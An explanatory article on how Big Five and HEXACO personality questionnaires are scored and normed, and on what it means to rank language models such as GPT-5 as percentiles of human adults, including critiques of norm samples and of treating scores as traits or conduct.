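# Reading language models' personality scores as percentiles of human adults

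## Personality questionnaires, scoring and norms

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements, such as "Is talkative", that people rate for how well each describes them. Psychologists combine the ratings into scores for a handful of traits, which are lasting tendencies in how a person thinks, feels and behaves, and interpret each score by comparing it with other people's. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and often report the results as percentiles of human adults, for example that a model is more agreeable than 90 percent of them. Models trained as assistants tend to score high on agreeableness, conscientiousness and honesty-humility. How informative such a percentile is about a model depends first on how the questionnaires work with people.

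### The Big Five and HEXACO

Most of these studies use one of two sets of traits, both of which psychologists derived from everyday language. They asked people to rate themselves or their acquaintances on the adjectives a language has for describing character, then ran factor analysis, a statistical method that groups adjectives whose ratings rise and fall together. Early work, mostly in English and with small sets of adjectives, produced five groups. *The HEXACO–60* (Ashton and Lee, 2009) reports that later studies with larger sets from many languages produced six. Both sets of traits summarize how people differ from one another.

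The five-group version is the Big Five. Soto and John, in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, divide each of its traits into three narrower ones, called facets, which double as compact definitions:

- Openness covers intellectual curiosity, creative imagination and sensitivity to art.
- Conscientiousness covers orderliness, persistence at work and reliability.
- Extraversion covers sociability, assertiveness and energy.
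- Agreeableness covers compassion, respectful treatment of others and trust in them.
- Neuroticism covers anxiety, low mood and emotional volatility.

Soto and John prefer the label "negative emotionality" to "neuroticism" because the everyday word "neurotic" sounds like a diagnosis. Some questionnaires score the opposite end of the same trait, called emotional stability.

HEXACO is the six-trait version, named after the traits' initials (with an X for extraversion). Lee and Ashton, in *The HEXACO Personality Inventory*, describe each trait by its high scorers. People high in honesty-humility avoid manipulating others, feel little temptation to break rules, and claim no special status. People high in emotionality worry, fear physical danger, need support and form strong attachments. Extraverts feel good about themselves, are at ease in front of groups and enjoy company. Agreeable people forgive,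 judge leniently, compromise and keep their temper. Conscientious people organize their time and surroundings, work hard, check for mistakes and think before deciding. People high in openness become absorbed in art and nature and take an interest in unusual ideas.

Agreeableness needs particular care because its meaning in HEXACO only partly overlaps with its meaning in the Big Five. Lee and Ashton call the HEXACO trait "Agreeableness (versus Anger)", and a quick temper lowers a person's score on it, whereas in the Big Five a quick temper mostly raises neuroticism. Compassion is central to Big Five agreeableness, but in HEXACO research it shifts between honesty-humility, emotionality and agreeableness, so Lee and Ashton gave it a separate altruism scale that counts toward none of the six trait scores.

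Ashton and Lee compared their agreeableness scale with the one in the NEO-FFI, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire, and found a correlation of .57 among 464 students and .51 among 734 adults in Oregon. The two scales therefore shared about a third of their variance in the student sample and a quarter in the Oregon sample. The two extraversion scales correlated at .74 and .66, and the two openness scales at .80 and .71. The Oregon adults had taken the questionnaires nine years apart, which probably explains part of why their correlations were lower. A respondent can therefore rank high on one agreeableness scale and near the middle on the other.

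### The inventories

Psychologists call a questionnaire that covers several traits an inventory. Six of them recur in work on language models.

| Inventory | Items | Traits | Items per trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFI | 44 | Big Five | 8 to 10 |
| BFI-2 | 60 | Big Five | 12 |
| IPIP Big Five markers | 50 | Big Five, with emotional stability for neuroticism | 10 |
| IPIP-NEO | 300 or 120 | Big Five | 60 or 24 |
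| HEXACO-60 | 60 | HEXACO | 10 |
| HEXACO-100 | 100 | HEXACO | 16, plus 4 altruism items |

The Big Five Inventory (BFI) dates from 1991, and the BFI-2 is Soto and John's revision of it. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is a collection of over 3,000 items that anyone may copy, edit or translate without permission or payment. The 50-item markers and the IPIP-NEO, a free counterpart to the copyrighted NEO PI-R inventory, both come from that pool. Johnson (2014), in *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*, cut the IPIP-NEO from 300 items to 120.

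### From answers to a score

Every item in the BFI-2 completes the sentence "I am someone who…". Respondents answer on a five-point scale: 1 for "disagree strongly", 2 for "disagree a little", 3 for neutral, 4 for "agree a little" and 5 for "agree strongly". Two of the agreeableness items, both carried over from the original BFI, are:

- "Is helpful and unselfish with others"
- "Tends to find fault with others"

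The first is forward-keyed, since agreement raises the agreeableness score. The second is reverse-keyed, since agreement lowers it. Before averaging, the scorer recodes every reverse-keyed answer by subtracting it from 6:

recoded answer = 6 − answer

On reverse-keyed items, 1 becomes 5, 2 becomes 4, and 3 stays the same. Someone who answers 4 to the item about being helpful and 2 to the reverse-keyed item about finding fault therefore scores 4 on both, which is reasonable because the two answers give much the same self-description. The trait score is the mean of all the answers on that scale after recoding. IPIP's scoring instructions use a sum, which can be converted to the 1-to-5 range by dividing it by the number of items.

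IPIP recommends alternating forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items because it keeps respondents reading. Reverse-keyed items also guard against acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with any item. If a scale has equal numbers of each kind, the effect of agreeing with every item cancels out. Soto and John built all the BFI-2 scales this way, but the older BFI's openness scale has eight forward-keyed items and two reverse-keyed ones. Recoding does not remove socially desirable responding, in which people choose the answer that makes a good impression over the accurate one.

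### From a score to a rank

A man who averages 4.2 on the BFI-2 conscientiousness scale has, on the whole, agreed a little that he is orderly, persistent and reliable. Whether he is unusually conscientious or quite ordinary depends on how other people answer, and people tend to describe themselves favourably on such items. To interpret his score, a psychologist needs a norm sample, which is a group of people whose scores on the same scale provide the mean, spread and ranks for comparison.

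Soto and John report figures for 1,000 adults, half of them women, who took the test on a personality website. Their mean for conscientiousness was 3.43 and their standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the mean, was 0.77. The z-score counts how many standard deviations a score lies above or below the norm mean:

z = (score − norm mean) / norm standard deviation

For this man z = (4.2 − 3.43) / 0.77 = 1.00. To turn that into a percentile rank, the percentage of the norm sample that scores below him, a common shortcut is to assume that scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve. Then

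percentile = 100 × Φ(z)

where Φ(z), the cumulative normal distribution, is the share of the curve lying below z. A z of 0 gives the 50th percentile, a z of 1 the 84th, a z of 2 the 98th, and a z of −1 the 16th. He is at the 84th percentile for conscientiousness.

If he happened to average 4.2 on every trait, his ranks would still differ:

| Trait | Norm mean | Norm standard deviation | z for a score of 4.2 | Percentile |
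|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.92 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 67 |
| Agreeableness | 3.68 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 79 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.43 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 84 |
| Extraversion | 3.23 | 0.80 | 1.21 | 89 |
| Neuroticism | 3.07 | 0.87 | 1.30 | 90 |

A percentile depends on the norm sample as much as on the trait. An openness score of 4.2 is at the 67th percentile of Soto and John's first sample, visitors to a personality website, who describe themselves as rather open-minded. The same score is at the 80th percentile of their second sample, university students.

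The number of items also limits how finely a scale can rank people. Twelve items cannot give a mean of exactly 4.2. The nearest possible means, 4.17 and 4.25, are at the 83rd and 86th percentiles for conscientiousness, so changing one answer by one step shifts this man's rank by two or three percentile points.

The normal curve is only an approximation, and it isn't needed when everyone's scores are available. The percentile can instead be found by counting the percentage of the norm sample who scored lower. The two methods differ mostly at the extremes, because the curve has no limits while the questionnaire's scores stop at 5. In Ashton and Lee's Oregon sample, honesty-humility had the most people at the ceiling of any HEXACO-60 scale, but only 0.7 percent, about five people out of 734, scored a perfect 5.0. Counting therefore puts a perfect score at the 99.3rd percentile. Pooling the men's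 and women's figures gives a mean of about 3.88 and a standard deviation of about 0.53, which put the same score at roughly the 98th percentile under the normal curve. This gap is small, but it can be much larger on a scale where many people score near the top, and a respondent who gives near-perfect answers will score in that range.

Researchers often use the formula anyway, since articles commonly print means and standard deviations but leave out the full distribution. Counting is possible for some inventories. IPIP's *Information about Norms and Data Sets* points to public files of individual answers to the IPIP-NEO and to the 50-item markers, the latter with over a million cases. The same page warns that most ready-made norms are misleading and that researchers should compare people with the group they actually belong to, such as the other students in a class. *Open-Source Personality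 Trait Norms for the United Kingdom and Ireland* (Twomey and Johnson, 2022) nevertheless provides tables by age group for the 300-item IPIP-NEO, based on 18,591 people.

### Giving a questionnaire to a language model

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. The software running the model then either picks a token at random according to those probabilities or always picks the most probable one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and researchers who want repeatable answers usually set it to zero.

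*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides the training of a language model into two phases. In the first, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of books, articles and websites. A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues the text it is given, so it may respond to a list of questionnaire items by writing more items instead of answering them. In the second phase, developers train the model further on examples written by people and on human judgements of its output, until it follows instructions and behaves as a helpful assistant. Developers call this phase post-training or fine-tuning; a plainer name is "assistant training". Nearly all the models that the public uses have had assistant training, and most personality research is about these models.

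A researcher gives a model a questionnaire by turning the form into a prompt, the text that the model receives as input. A typical prompt contains a statement that some characteristics may or may not apply, the five answer options, the items and a request to rate each one. A program then extracts the ratings from the reply, recodes the reverse-keyed ones and averages them, as for a person. Another method uses the probability that the model assigns to each of the five options instead of a written reply.

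This leaves the researcher with many small choices. Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, tried to cover them systematically with the BFI. They combined five prompt templates, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five ways of labelling the options (such as numbers, letters or Roman numerals) and two orders for listing them, to make 2,500 versions. The model saw 17 to 27 items at a time, in random order and at temperature zero. They reworded the items because the originals are public and probably appear in the training text, so a model might recall a familiar answer instead of responding to the content.

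The study mainly tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old. Across all the prompt versions, the model's trait scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4, against 0.7 to 0.9 in the human norms. Because this compares one model under many prompts with many different people, it shows that the model's scores were fairly steady but reveals little about how models differ from each other. About 3 percent of the results fell far from the rest. Nearly all of those came from Arabic or Chinese prompts with numbered options that ran downward from agreement, so that "1" meant "strongly agree". The model most likely mixed up what the numbers meant. By contrast, according to IPIP's guidance, item order and the number of answer options make little difference to people's results.

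A model's mean score is converted to a percentile with the same z formula as a person's, using the same human mean and standard deviation. The instructions fit a model less well, because people who take the 50-item IPIP markers are told to describe themselves in relation to others they know of their own sex and roughly their own age, and a language model has no sex or age.

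## What a model's percentile claims

*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* (Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2026) provides the figures needed to rank OpenAI's GPT-5 against human adults. The team gave GPT-5 and two older OpenAI models the 44-item BFI 20 times each and averaged the runs. For comparison, they included human figures from a 2003 study by Sanjay Srivastava and colleagues, converted to the 1-to-5 range. That study sampled 132,515 adults aged 21 to 60 who took the questionnaire online, according to Macmillan's *Average Big Five scores vary somewhat with age and sex*, a textbook graph of the same data.

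### GPT-5 on the BFI

For agreeableness, z = (4.27 − 3.66) / 0.72 = 0.85, which puts GPT-5 at about the 80th percentile of these adults. The same calculation gives its rank on the other traits:

| Trait | GPT-5 mean | Human mean | Human SD | z | Percentile | Percentile of a 5.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.69 | 3.98 | 0.66 | 1.08 | 86 | 94 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.69 | 3.55 | 0.73 | 1.56 | 94 | 98 |
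| Extraversion | 3.10 | 3.18 | 0.90 | −0.09 | 46 | 98 |
| Agreeableness | 4.27 | 3.66 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 80 | 97 |
| Neuroticism | 2.11 | 3.04 | 0.88 | −1.06 | 15 | 99 |

GPT-5's conscientiousness can fairly be called "extreme", since only about 6 adults in 100 would score higher. Its agreeableness is high but not extreme, since about 20 in 100 would score higher, and its extraversion is slightly below average. GPT-5 averaged 4.69 on both openness and conscientiousness, but it ranks eight percentile points lower on openness, where the human mean is higher.

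Individual runs varied around these averages, most for extraversion, where the standard deviation across runs was 0.37. A run one standard deviation below GPT-5's mean would rank at the 31st percentile, and a run one standard deviation above it at the 63rd.

The last column of the table gives the highest percentile a respondent can reach on each trait. It is below 100 because the percentiles come from a normal curve, which continues past the questionnaire's maximum score of 5.00. Someone who gave the most agreeable answer to every item would score 5.00 but reach only the 97th percentile. For openness the limit is the 94th, so no set of answers could put a respondent in the top 5 percent. A percentile in the mid-nineties can therefore mean the maximum score on one trait and a high score below the maximum on another.

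### Older GPT models on the HEXACO-60

The BFI has no honesty-humility scale. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, gave the HEXACO-60 to 365 British adults and about 400 times each to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. All three are old models by now. The adults came from a sample that matched the UK population by age, sex and ethnicity. Peereboom and colleagues compared means and did not report percentiles, but their figures are enough to work them out:

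| Trait | Human mean | Human SD | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | 3.58 | 0.65 | 3.60 (51st) | 4.63 (95th) | 4.46 (91st) |
| Emotionality | 3.28 | 0.66 | 3.18 (44th) | 3.25 (48th) | 3.19 (45th) |
| Extraversion | 3.01 | 0.71 | 3.85 (88th) | 4.23 (96th) | 3.51 (76th) |
| Agreeableness | 3.24 | 0.61 | 3.61 (73rd) | 4.05 (91st) | 3.75 (80th) |
| Conscientiousness | 3.70 | 0.54 | 3.95 (68th) | 4.49 (93rd) | 3.90 (64th) |
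| Openness | 3.57 | 0.63 | 4.03 (77th) | 4.21 (85th) | 3.87 (68th) |

Even within one company's models, a high rank on the "assistant" traits was common but far from universal. GPT-4 ranked above the 90th percentile on four of the six traits. GPT-4 Turbo, the next version, ranked that high only on honesty-humility. Its conscientiousness was near the 64th percentile, and Peereboom and colleagues found no significant difference between its scores on that trait and people's. GPT-3.5 Turbo's honesty-humility was almost exactly average.

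Statistical significance is a poor guide to how unusual a score is. GPT-3.5 Turbo's emotionality ranks at the 44th percentile, yet it differed significantly from people's. With hundreds of answer sheets from both the model and people, even a small difference between means becomes detectable.

In *On the Psychology of GPT-4*, Barua, Brase and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the longer HEXACO-100. They too found very high honesty-humility, with means from 4.30 to 4.69 depending on the temperature, and judged the other traits to be within the normal human range. Their evidence is thin because GPT-4 often would not answer. They allowed up to 50 attempts at each of three temperatures and ended up with eight usable answer sheets.

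### The first percentiles

Researchers were ranking language models against people before ChatGPT existed. In *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, Caron and Srivastava (2022) tested BERT and GPT-2, two small base models from 2018 and 2019. Because neither model could fill in a questionnaire, Caron and Srivastava turned each of the 50 IPIP items into a sentence with a gap, such as "I am {blank} the life of the party". The model's answer was whichever of "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" and "always" it gave the highest probability. They then looked up each trait score, on a scale from 0 to 40, in a public file of about 1,015,000 people who had taken the test online.

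| Trait | BERT percentile | GPT-2 percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 42 | 54 |
| Agreeableness | 39 | 25 |
| Conscientiousness | 54 | 73 |
| Emotional stability | 60 | 71 |
| Openness | 24 | 39 |

Every rank was within 26 points of the human median. Caron and Srivastava suggested that the training text partly reflected the spread of personality in the population and that the models had learned this.

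That conclusion is hard to draw from average-looking scores. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, point out that human averages are often close to the middle of the scale, and that crude answering habits also produce scores there. Someone who filled every gap with "sometimes" would score 20 out of 40 on all five traits. Under the normal curve, that is the 52nd percentile for extraversion, the 53rd for emotional stability, the 31st for conscientiousness, the 14th for agreeableness and the 8th for openness. The low ranks on the last two mean this habit cannot explain all of the results. Still, an average rank on one or two traits is very weak evidence of a humanlike personality.

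Caron and Srivastava also printed the means and standard deviations of their human sample, so readers can check the normal-curve shortcut against the reported percentiles. The shortcut gives a higher percentile in all ten cases, by one to seven points. The largest gap is for BERT's agreeableness, which is at the 46th percentile by the formula and the 39th in their table. Human agreeableness scores bunch toward the top, so the median is above the mean, whereas the two are equal in a normal curve. GPT-5's 80th percentile could easily be off by a few points for the same reason. On these norms, a perfect agreeableness score would reach only the 95th percentile by the formula.

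Four years later, *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine assistant models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 603,322 people from the same public file. The models' scores overlapped most with the human scores on extraversion. On the other four traits, the models generally scored higher than people, by the widest margins on conscientiousness and emotional stability. Assistant training is an obvious possible cause of the change since BERT and GPT-2, but the newer models are also far larger and answered in a different format.

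Shao and colleagues let the models reply "N/A" when an item had no stable counterpart in an AI system. After up to five attempts per item, 22 percent of the conscientiousness answers and 27 percent of the emotional stability answers were still missing, and the researchers averaged the rest. Everyone in the human sample had answered all 50 items. The two scales with the widest gaps between models and people are therefore ones on which the models left many items blank.

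### Three readings of "80th percentile"

The sentence "GPT-5 is at the 80th percentile for agreeableness" can make three different claims:

- The answer-sheet reading: GPT-5's answers earn a higher score than the answers of about 80 percent of the norm sample.
- The trait reading: GPT-5 has more agreeableness than about 80 percent of those people have.
- The conduct reading: GPT-5 will behave as a person at the 80th percentile does, for instance by being considerate, trusting others and cooperating with them.

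The answer-sheet reading is true whenever the arithmetic is right, even if the thing described doesn't exist. In *Perceptions of Monica Geller in Friends*, researchers had people rate a sitcom character on the BFI and the HEXACO-60, then converted the ratings to z-scores using US norms. Monica can therefore have a percentile rank for conscientiousness. The rank shows how viewers see her, but it can't predict her future conduct because she is fictional.

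Psychologists usually have good reason to infer more from a person's score. *Measure what Matters* (2025) notes that high honesty-humility often predicts ethical decisions, and Sakai and colleagues cite research in which agreeable people cooperated more and were easier to exploit. A person's percentile is useful largely because of findings like these, and readers who know of them will tend to read all three claims into a percentile.

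Researchers sometimes switch between the readings without saying so. Sakai and colleagues observe that each model's scores barely changed over 20 runs and conclude that the traits "reliably characterize each model". Steady scores show that a model answers the questionnaire consistently, which a fixed answering habit would also produce. They then suggest that GPT-5 may score higher on conscientiousness than its predecessors because it makes up fewer facts and reasons more consistently. This explanation assumes that the scale tracks conduct. They are more careful at the end of the paper, where they warn against thinking that a model takes on traits as a person would.

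Barua and colleagues look for a middle position. They doubt that it is clear what it would mean for a model to have a personality, and take the tests to measure the personality that users perceive. That is a claim about how the model comes across in conversation, but no user rated anything in their study, and GPT-4 filled in the questionnaire about itself. Monica Geller's viewers, by contrast, reported their own perceptions of her. Shao and colleagues keep to the answer-sheet reading. They say their human comparison describes where the scores fall and does not assume that people and models are psychologically equivalent.

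### What the trait and conduct readings assume

We need several assumptions to infer a trait from questionnaire answers and then predict behavior from that trait. When the test-taker is human, most of these assumptions hold well enough that nobody states them.

1. The norms are suitable. The norm sample answered the same items under similar instructions, and it is a sensible group in which to rank a model. Ye and colleagues point out that the right reference population for language models is still undefined.
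2. There is a definite respondent. A person's score belongs to that person, whereas a model's answers can change with the text in its prompt. When Caron and Srivastava put various personality descriptions in front of the items, BERT's ranks for conscientiousness and emotional stability ran from nearly 0 to nearly 100.
3. The content of the items drives the answers. The score would mean little if it came from the order of the options or a habit of agreeing.
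4. The answers are candid, or at least no more flattering than those of the norm sample. People flatter themselves as well, and a bias that everyone shares to the same degree leaves the ranks unchanged.
5. The items measure the same trait in models as in people, on the same scale, so that a 4.27 reflects the same level of agreeableness whoever produced it.
6. The trait has its usual link to conduct.

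The trait reading depends on the first five premises. The conduct reading, as people normally arrive at it, depends on all six.

Even with the prompt fixed, it is unclear who the respondent is. Peereboom and colleagues point out that a model trained on the writing of countless people might resemble one average individual, or a whole population from which each run draws a member. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) also treats the matter as unsettled, though it follows the usual practice of counting a model as one individual. This affects what a percentile means. If a model is like a population, then 4.27 is a group mean, and ranking it among individuals' scores is a mismatch, like ranking Norway's average height among the heights of individual people.

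The fifth premise assumes that a model has the trait and that the questionnaire measures it as it does in people. A model will nearly always produce some answers, and any answers can be averaged, so a score is not evidence for either assumption. Sühr and colleagues compare this to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but nobody would conclude from a reading of zero that the robot was dead. Peereboom and colleagues looked for the six HEXACO traits in the pattern of the GPT models' answers and did not find them.

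Even a small departure from these premises can matter. Suppose that GPT-5 does have a level of agreeableness, but that its answers run 0.3 of an answer step higher than those of an equally agreeable person, because it describes itself slightly more favorably or uses "agree strongly" more freely. The comparable human score is then 3.97, which is at the 67th percentile instead of the 80th. A model may still be very considerate in practice when a premise fails, but if its answers have some other source, the percentile isn't good evidence that it is considerate.

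Researchers can test the conduct reading without settling whether models have traits, by checking whether models that score higher also behave more agreeably. A positive result would justify using the scores to compare models with one another. To say that GPT-5 behaves like a person at the 80th percentile, researchers would also have to show that models and people with the same score behave alike.

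Sakai and colleagues had three models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which a player does better in any single round by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Each game lasted ten rounds, against one of five fixed strategies. The models played once with only the rules in the prompt and once with their own BFI scores added. All three cooperated more with their scores added, although the scores should have changed little if they already described how a model plays. With only the rules, GPT-5 often betrayed its opponent in the last round, when the opponent could no longer retaliate. With its scores in the prompt, it cooperated almost all the time with opponents that always cooperated or that cooperated until betrayed. The scores evidently worked as an instruction. However, people might also cooperate more after being told they are agreeable,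 and no human group played these games for comparison.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested the link more directly, with a questionnaire about habits specific to language models, such as refusing harmless requests. Contreras gave it to 25 models and had 151 people rate samples of the models' replies to ordinary prompts. The correlation between models' descriptions of themselves and people's ratings averaged .09 across five traits. The ratings were consistent enough to allow correlations of at least .55, so noise in them cannot explain a figure so close to zero. Wordiness was a partial exception at .40, although that estimate is uncertain with only 25 models. The questionnaire contains no BFI items, so the result does not establish what GPT-5's agreeableness score predicts. It does rule out one explanation for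 a weak link, that the questions were about human habits models lack.

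## Which adults, and what counts as one model

A percentile ranks a score within a particular group of people. In studies of language models, that group is mostly volunteers who took a free personality test online. GPT-5's placement at the 80th percentile for agreeableness depends on who those volunteers were. It also depends on what the researcher counts as one respondent, because the same model can answer differently in another language, under another prompt or on another day.

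### The people behind the norms

The human BFI figures in that calculation come from *Development of Personality in Early and Middle Adulthood* (Srivastava, John and colleagues, 2003), whose respondents took the questionnaire on a public website. The press release, which ran on ScienceBlog as *personality not set by 30 can change throughout life*, directed readers interested in their own results to the same site. The sample has nobody over 60, and it probably overrepresents people who were online around 2000 and curious about their personality. With 132,515 people, chance hardly affects the mean (the standard error for agreeableness is about 0.002 of an answer step), but adding more volunteers of the same kind would not make the sample more representative of adults.

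Srivastava and colleagues found that agreeableness and conscientiousness rose through early and middle adulthood, so GPT-5 would rank higher on both among this sample's younger respondents than among its older ones.

Johnson's IPIP-NEO data also come from volunteers. Srivastava's University of Oregon page on measuring the Big Five mentions Johnson's website for curious readers who want longer questionnaires and more detailed feedback. Twomey and Johnson drew their British and Irish norms from these data and made separate tables for ages 14 to 17, 18 to 25, and 30 and over. A comparison with adults should leave out the first table, but nothing about a language model helps to choose between the other two.

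For the 50-item IPIP markers, researchers usually use data from the Open-Source Psychometrics Project, a website that offers free tests and publishes its visitors' answers. IPIP advises against the smaller of its two files for these items, which has 19,719 cases, partly because it is unclear whether one of the five scores measures neuroticism or emotional stability. Guessing wrong would turn a 90th percentile into a 10th. The larger is the million-person file that Caron and Srivastava used to rank BERT and GPT-2. From this file, Shao and colleagues kept only complete questionnaires from internet addresses that appeared once, which left 603,322 people, or 59 percent. Their rule removes people who took the test repeatedly, but also families and students who share a connection.

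*Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses one of Lee and Ashton's HEXACO samples, which covers 347,192 people in 48 countries, though not mainland China. Women in the sample score higher than men on emotionality, by 0.41 standard deviations in South Korea, 0.98 in the United States and 1.19 in Argentina. In the United States, a score halfway between the men's and women's means is at about the 69th percentile among men and the 31st among women. A psychologist can pick the right comparison group for a person, but a model's score has to be compared with a sample that pools the sexes, and usually the countries as well.

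Some samples do resemble a whole population, but they are smaller, such as Peereboom and colleagues' 365 British adults, or use very short tests. *The 10-Item Big Five Inventory* provides norms from a large representative sample of German adults, but its questionnaire has only two items per trait. The mean of two answers can take only nine values between 1 and 5, which is too coarse to distinguish an 80th percentile from an 85th.

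Norms also go out of date. Uttl and co-authors (2025) give the example of the Personality Assessment Inventory, a clinical questionnaire with American norms from around 1990. In a 2019 study, American adults who answered online scored 7.6 points above those norms for depression, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10, so an average member of the newer group would be at about the 78th percentile of the old one. BFI scores may not have drifted as much, but the test's most popular norms are more than 20 years old.

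### What test standards ask of norms

The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) and two other American associations jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which NCME's *Testing Standards* page describes as the gold standard for guidance on testing. The course slides *Norms and Standardized Scores* quote two of its requirements. Under Standard 5.8, norms should come from clearly described populations, which should include the groups with whom test users would ordinarily want to compare the people they test. Under Standard 5.9, researchers should give details of how they drew the sample, what share of those invited took part, any weighting, the dates of testing and how precise the norms are.

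An open website can't report a participation rate, because nobody knows how many people saw the test and left. Standard 5.8 is harder to satisfy for a model, since the right comparison depends on how the scores will be used. A hospital considering a chatbot for its reception desk might want to compare it with receptionists. A company choosing between chatbots needs scores from other models. It is hard to think of a decision that would naturally call for comparing a model with visitors to a personality website.

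The IPIP site publishes no norms at all. This was the policy of Lewis Goldberg, the psychologist who wrote most of the site's items and oversaw it until his death. The site recommends "local norms" from a person's own group, because a researcher may never find a population that the people being tested represent. A model doesn't belong to any group of people, so this advice gives no human norms for it. Srivastava suggests on the University of Oregon page that "comparison samples" is probably a better term than "norms". It doesn't imply that the people in the sample define what is normal.

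### Swapping the table

Published figures show how much the choice of comparison group matters. Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024), in *Personality testing of large language models*, gave the HEXACO-100 to several models, including GPT-3.5, and compared the scores with Lee and Ashton's online respondents. The table uses the normal curve to rank the same GPT-3.5 scores against those respondents and against Peereboom and colleagues' British adults, with standard deviations in brackets.

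| Trait | GPT-3.5 score | Online respondents' mean | Percentile | British adults' mean | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | 3.91 | 3.30 (0.74) | 80 | 3.58 (0.65) | 69 |
| Emotionality | 3.13 | 3.12 (0.63) | 51 | 3.28 (0.66) | 41 |
| Extraversion | 3.51 | 3.22 (0.64) | 67 | 3.01 (0.71) | 76 |
| Agreeableness | 3.35 | 2.78 (0.63) | 82 | 3.24 (0.61) | 57 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.53 | 3.52 (0.55) | 51 | 3.70 (0.54) | 38 |
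| Openness | 3.94 | 3.69 (0.57) | 67 | 3.57 (0.63) | 72 |

GPT-3.5's honesty-humility falls from the 80th percentile to the 69th, although its answers are the same. Its agreeableness falls 25 points, from clearly high to slightly above average. Extraversion and openness rise, so no single correction would convert one set of ranks into the other.

Part of the difference may come from the test forms, since the online respondents took the HEXACO-100 and the British adults took the shorter HEXACO-60. But the form can't explain all of it. Ashton and Lee's Oregon adults also took the HEXACO-60, and among them an honesty-humility score of 3.91 is at the 52nd percentile, 17 points lower than among the British adults.

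The verbal label also depends on the cutoff. Bodroža and colleagues call a score high or low only if it is more than one standard deviation from the human mean, above the 84th percentile or below the 16th. IPIP's guidance on interpreting scores suggests half a standard deviation, or about the 69th and 31st percentiles. With the same norms, GPT-3.5's honesty-humility is "average" by the first rule and "high" by the second.

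### Whom respondents compare themselves with

People judge themselves against those around them, but using a norm table means assuming that people with the same score judged themselves by the same standard. Someone who is usually on time may choose the neutral answer to an item about punctuality if they work in a very punctual office, but "agree strongly" if they work in a more relaxed one.

Steven Heine and colleagues demonstrated this reference-group effect between cultures in 2002. Experts on both regions agreed that East Asians are more collectivistic than North Americans, but average scores on standard questionnaires did not show the difference. The difference became clearer when the researchers changed whom people compared themselves with. If people rate themselves against their neighbors, two quite different populations can have similar averages.

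It is hard to say what a language model's equivalent of neighbors would be. Bodroža and colleagues began with "Pretend you are a human", which implies a comparison with people but does not specify which people. Shao and colleagues asked each model to answer as the current AI model, from its usual stable tendencies, and named no comparison group. The comparison group could matter a lot for an item such as "I pay attention to details". An assistant that can check thousands of lines of code without tiring might reasonably "strongly agree" if it compares itself with people, but the neutral option could be just as accurate if it compares itself with other assistants.

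A model may not compare itself with anyone when it answers a personality item. It may produce "agree strongly" because helpful, careful characters describe themselves that way in its training text, or because assistant training rewarded similar statements. Its score and a person's would then come from different kinds of judgment, even though both use the same 1 to 5 scale. A researcher could test for a reference-group effect by giving the same items twice, once with "compared with most adults" in the instructions and once with "compared with other AI assistants". If the scores changed, the model's human percentile would depend partly on the comparison group, which the usual prompts don't specify.

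### One model, one prompt or one run

Even with agreed norms, a researcher must decide whose score to look up. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) reports that some published work treats a model as one individual and some treats it as a population, and it uses each view in its experiments.

With ordinary prompts, runs of a model do not seem to differ from one another as separate people do. When Sühr and colleagues gave models the BFI-2 without describing a character for them to play, the completed questionnaires varied too little for a factor analysis, even at higher temperatures. To get enough variety, they had to add character descriptions or fix the answer to the first item. The resulting differences come largely from what the researchers put in the prompt, so they are little evidence of how much a model's answers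 would vary without those additions.

The standard deviation in a norm table measures how much people differ from one another. A model's run-to-run standard deviation is closer to how much one person's scores would vary if they took the test repeatedly. Twenty runs of GPT-5 give a more precise estimate of its mean, but they are still 20 measurements of one model. Ranking that mean among people with the z formula requires the standard deviation between people. Using the run-to-run figure instead would greatly exaggerate small differences.

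The study by Choi and colleagues shows how easily variation between runs of a model can be confused with variation between people. They asked six models to rate a newly hired candidate on the HEXACO-100, giving only the candidate's sex. With 400 runs for each model, language and sex, they counted 19,200 "person-equivalent observations". They divided the gap between the ratings of women and men by the standard deviation across runs. For Claude Opus 4.5 in Korean, the gap in emotionality was 2.04 standard deviations, five times the 0.41 that Lee and Ashton found between Korean women and men.

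But the Korean figure is a difference divided by the spread among Korean people. If the ratings of women and men differ by 0.4 of an answer step, that is 0.6 standard deviations when the spread is 0.65, as it might be among people, and 1.3 when it is 0.3, as it might be among runs of one model. Some of the fivefold difference may therefore reflect how similar the runs were. Choi and colleagues warn that their ratings and human self-reports measure different things and that the comparison is only of size.

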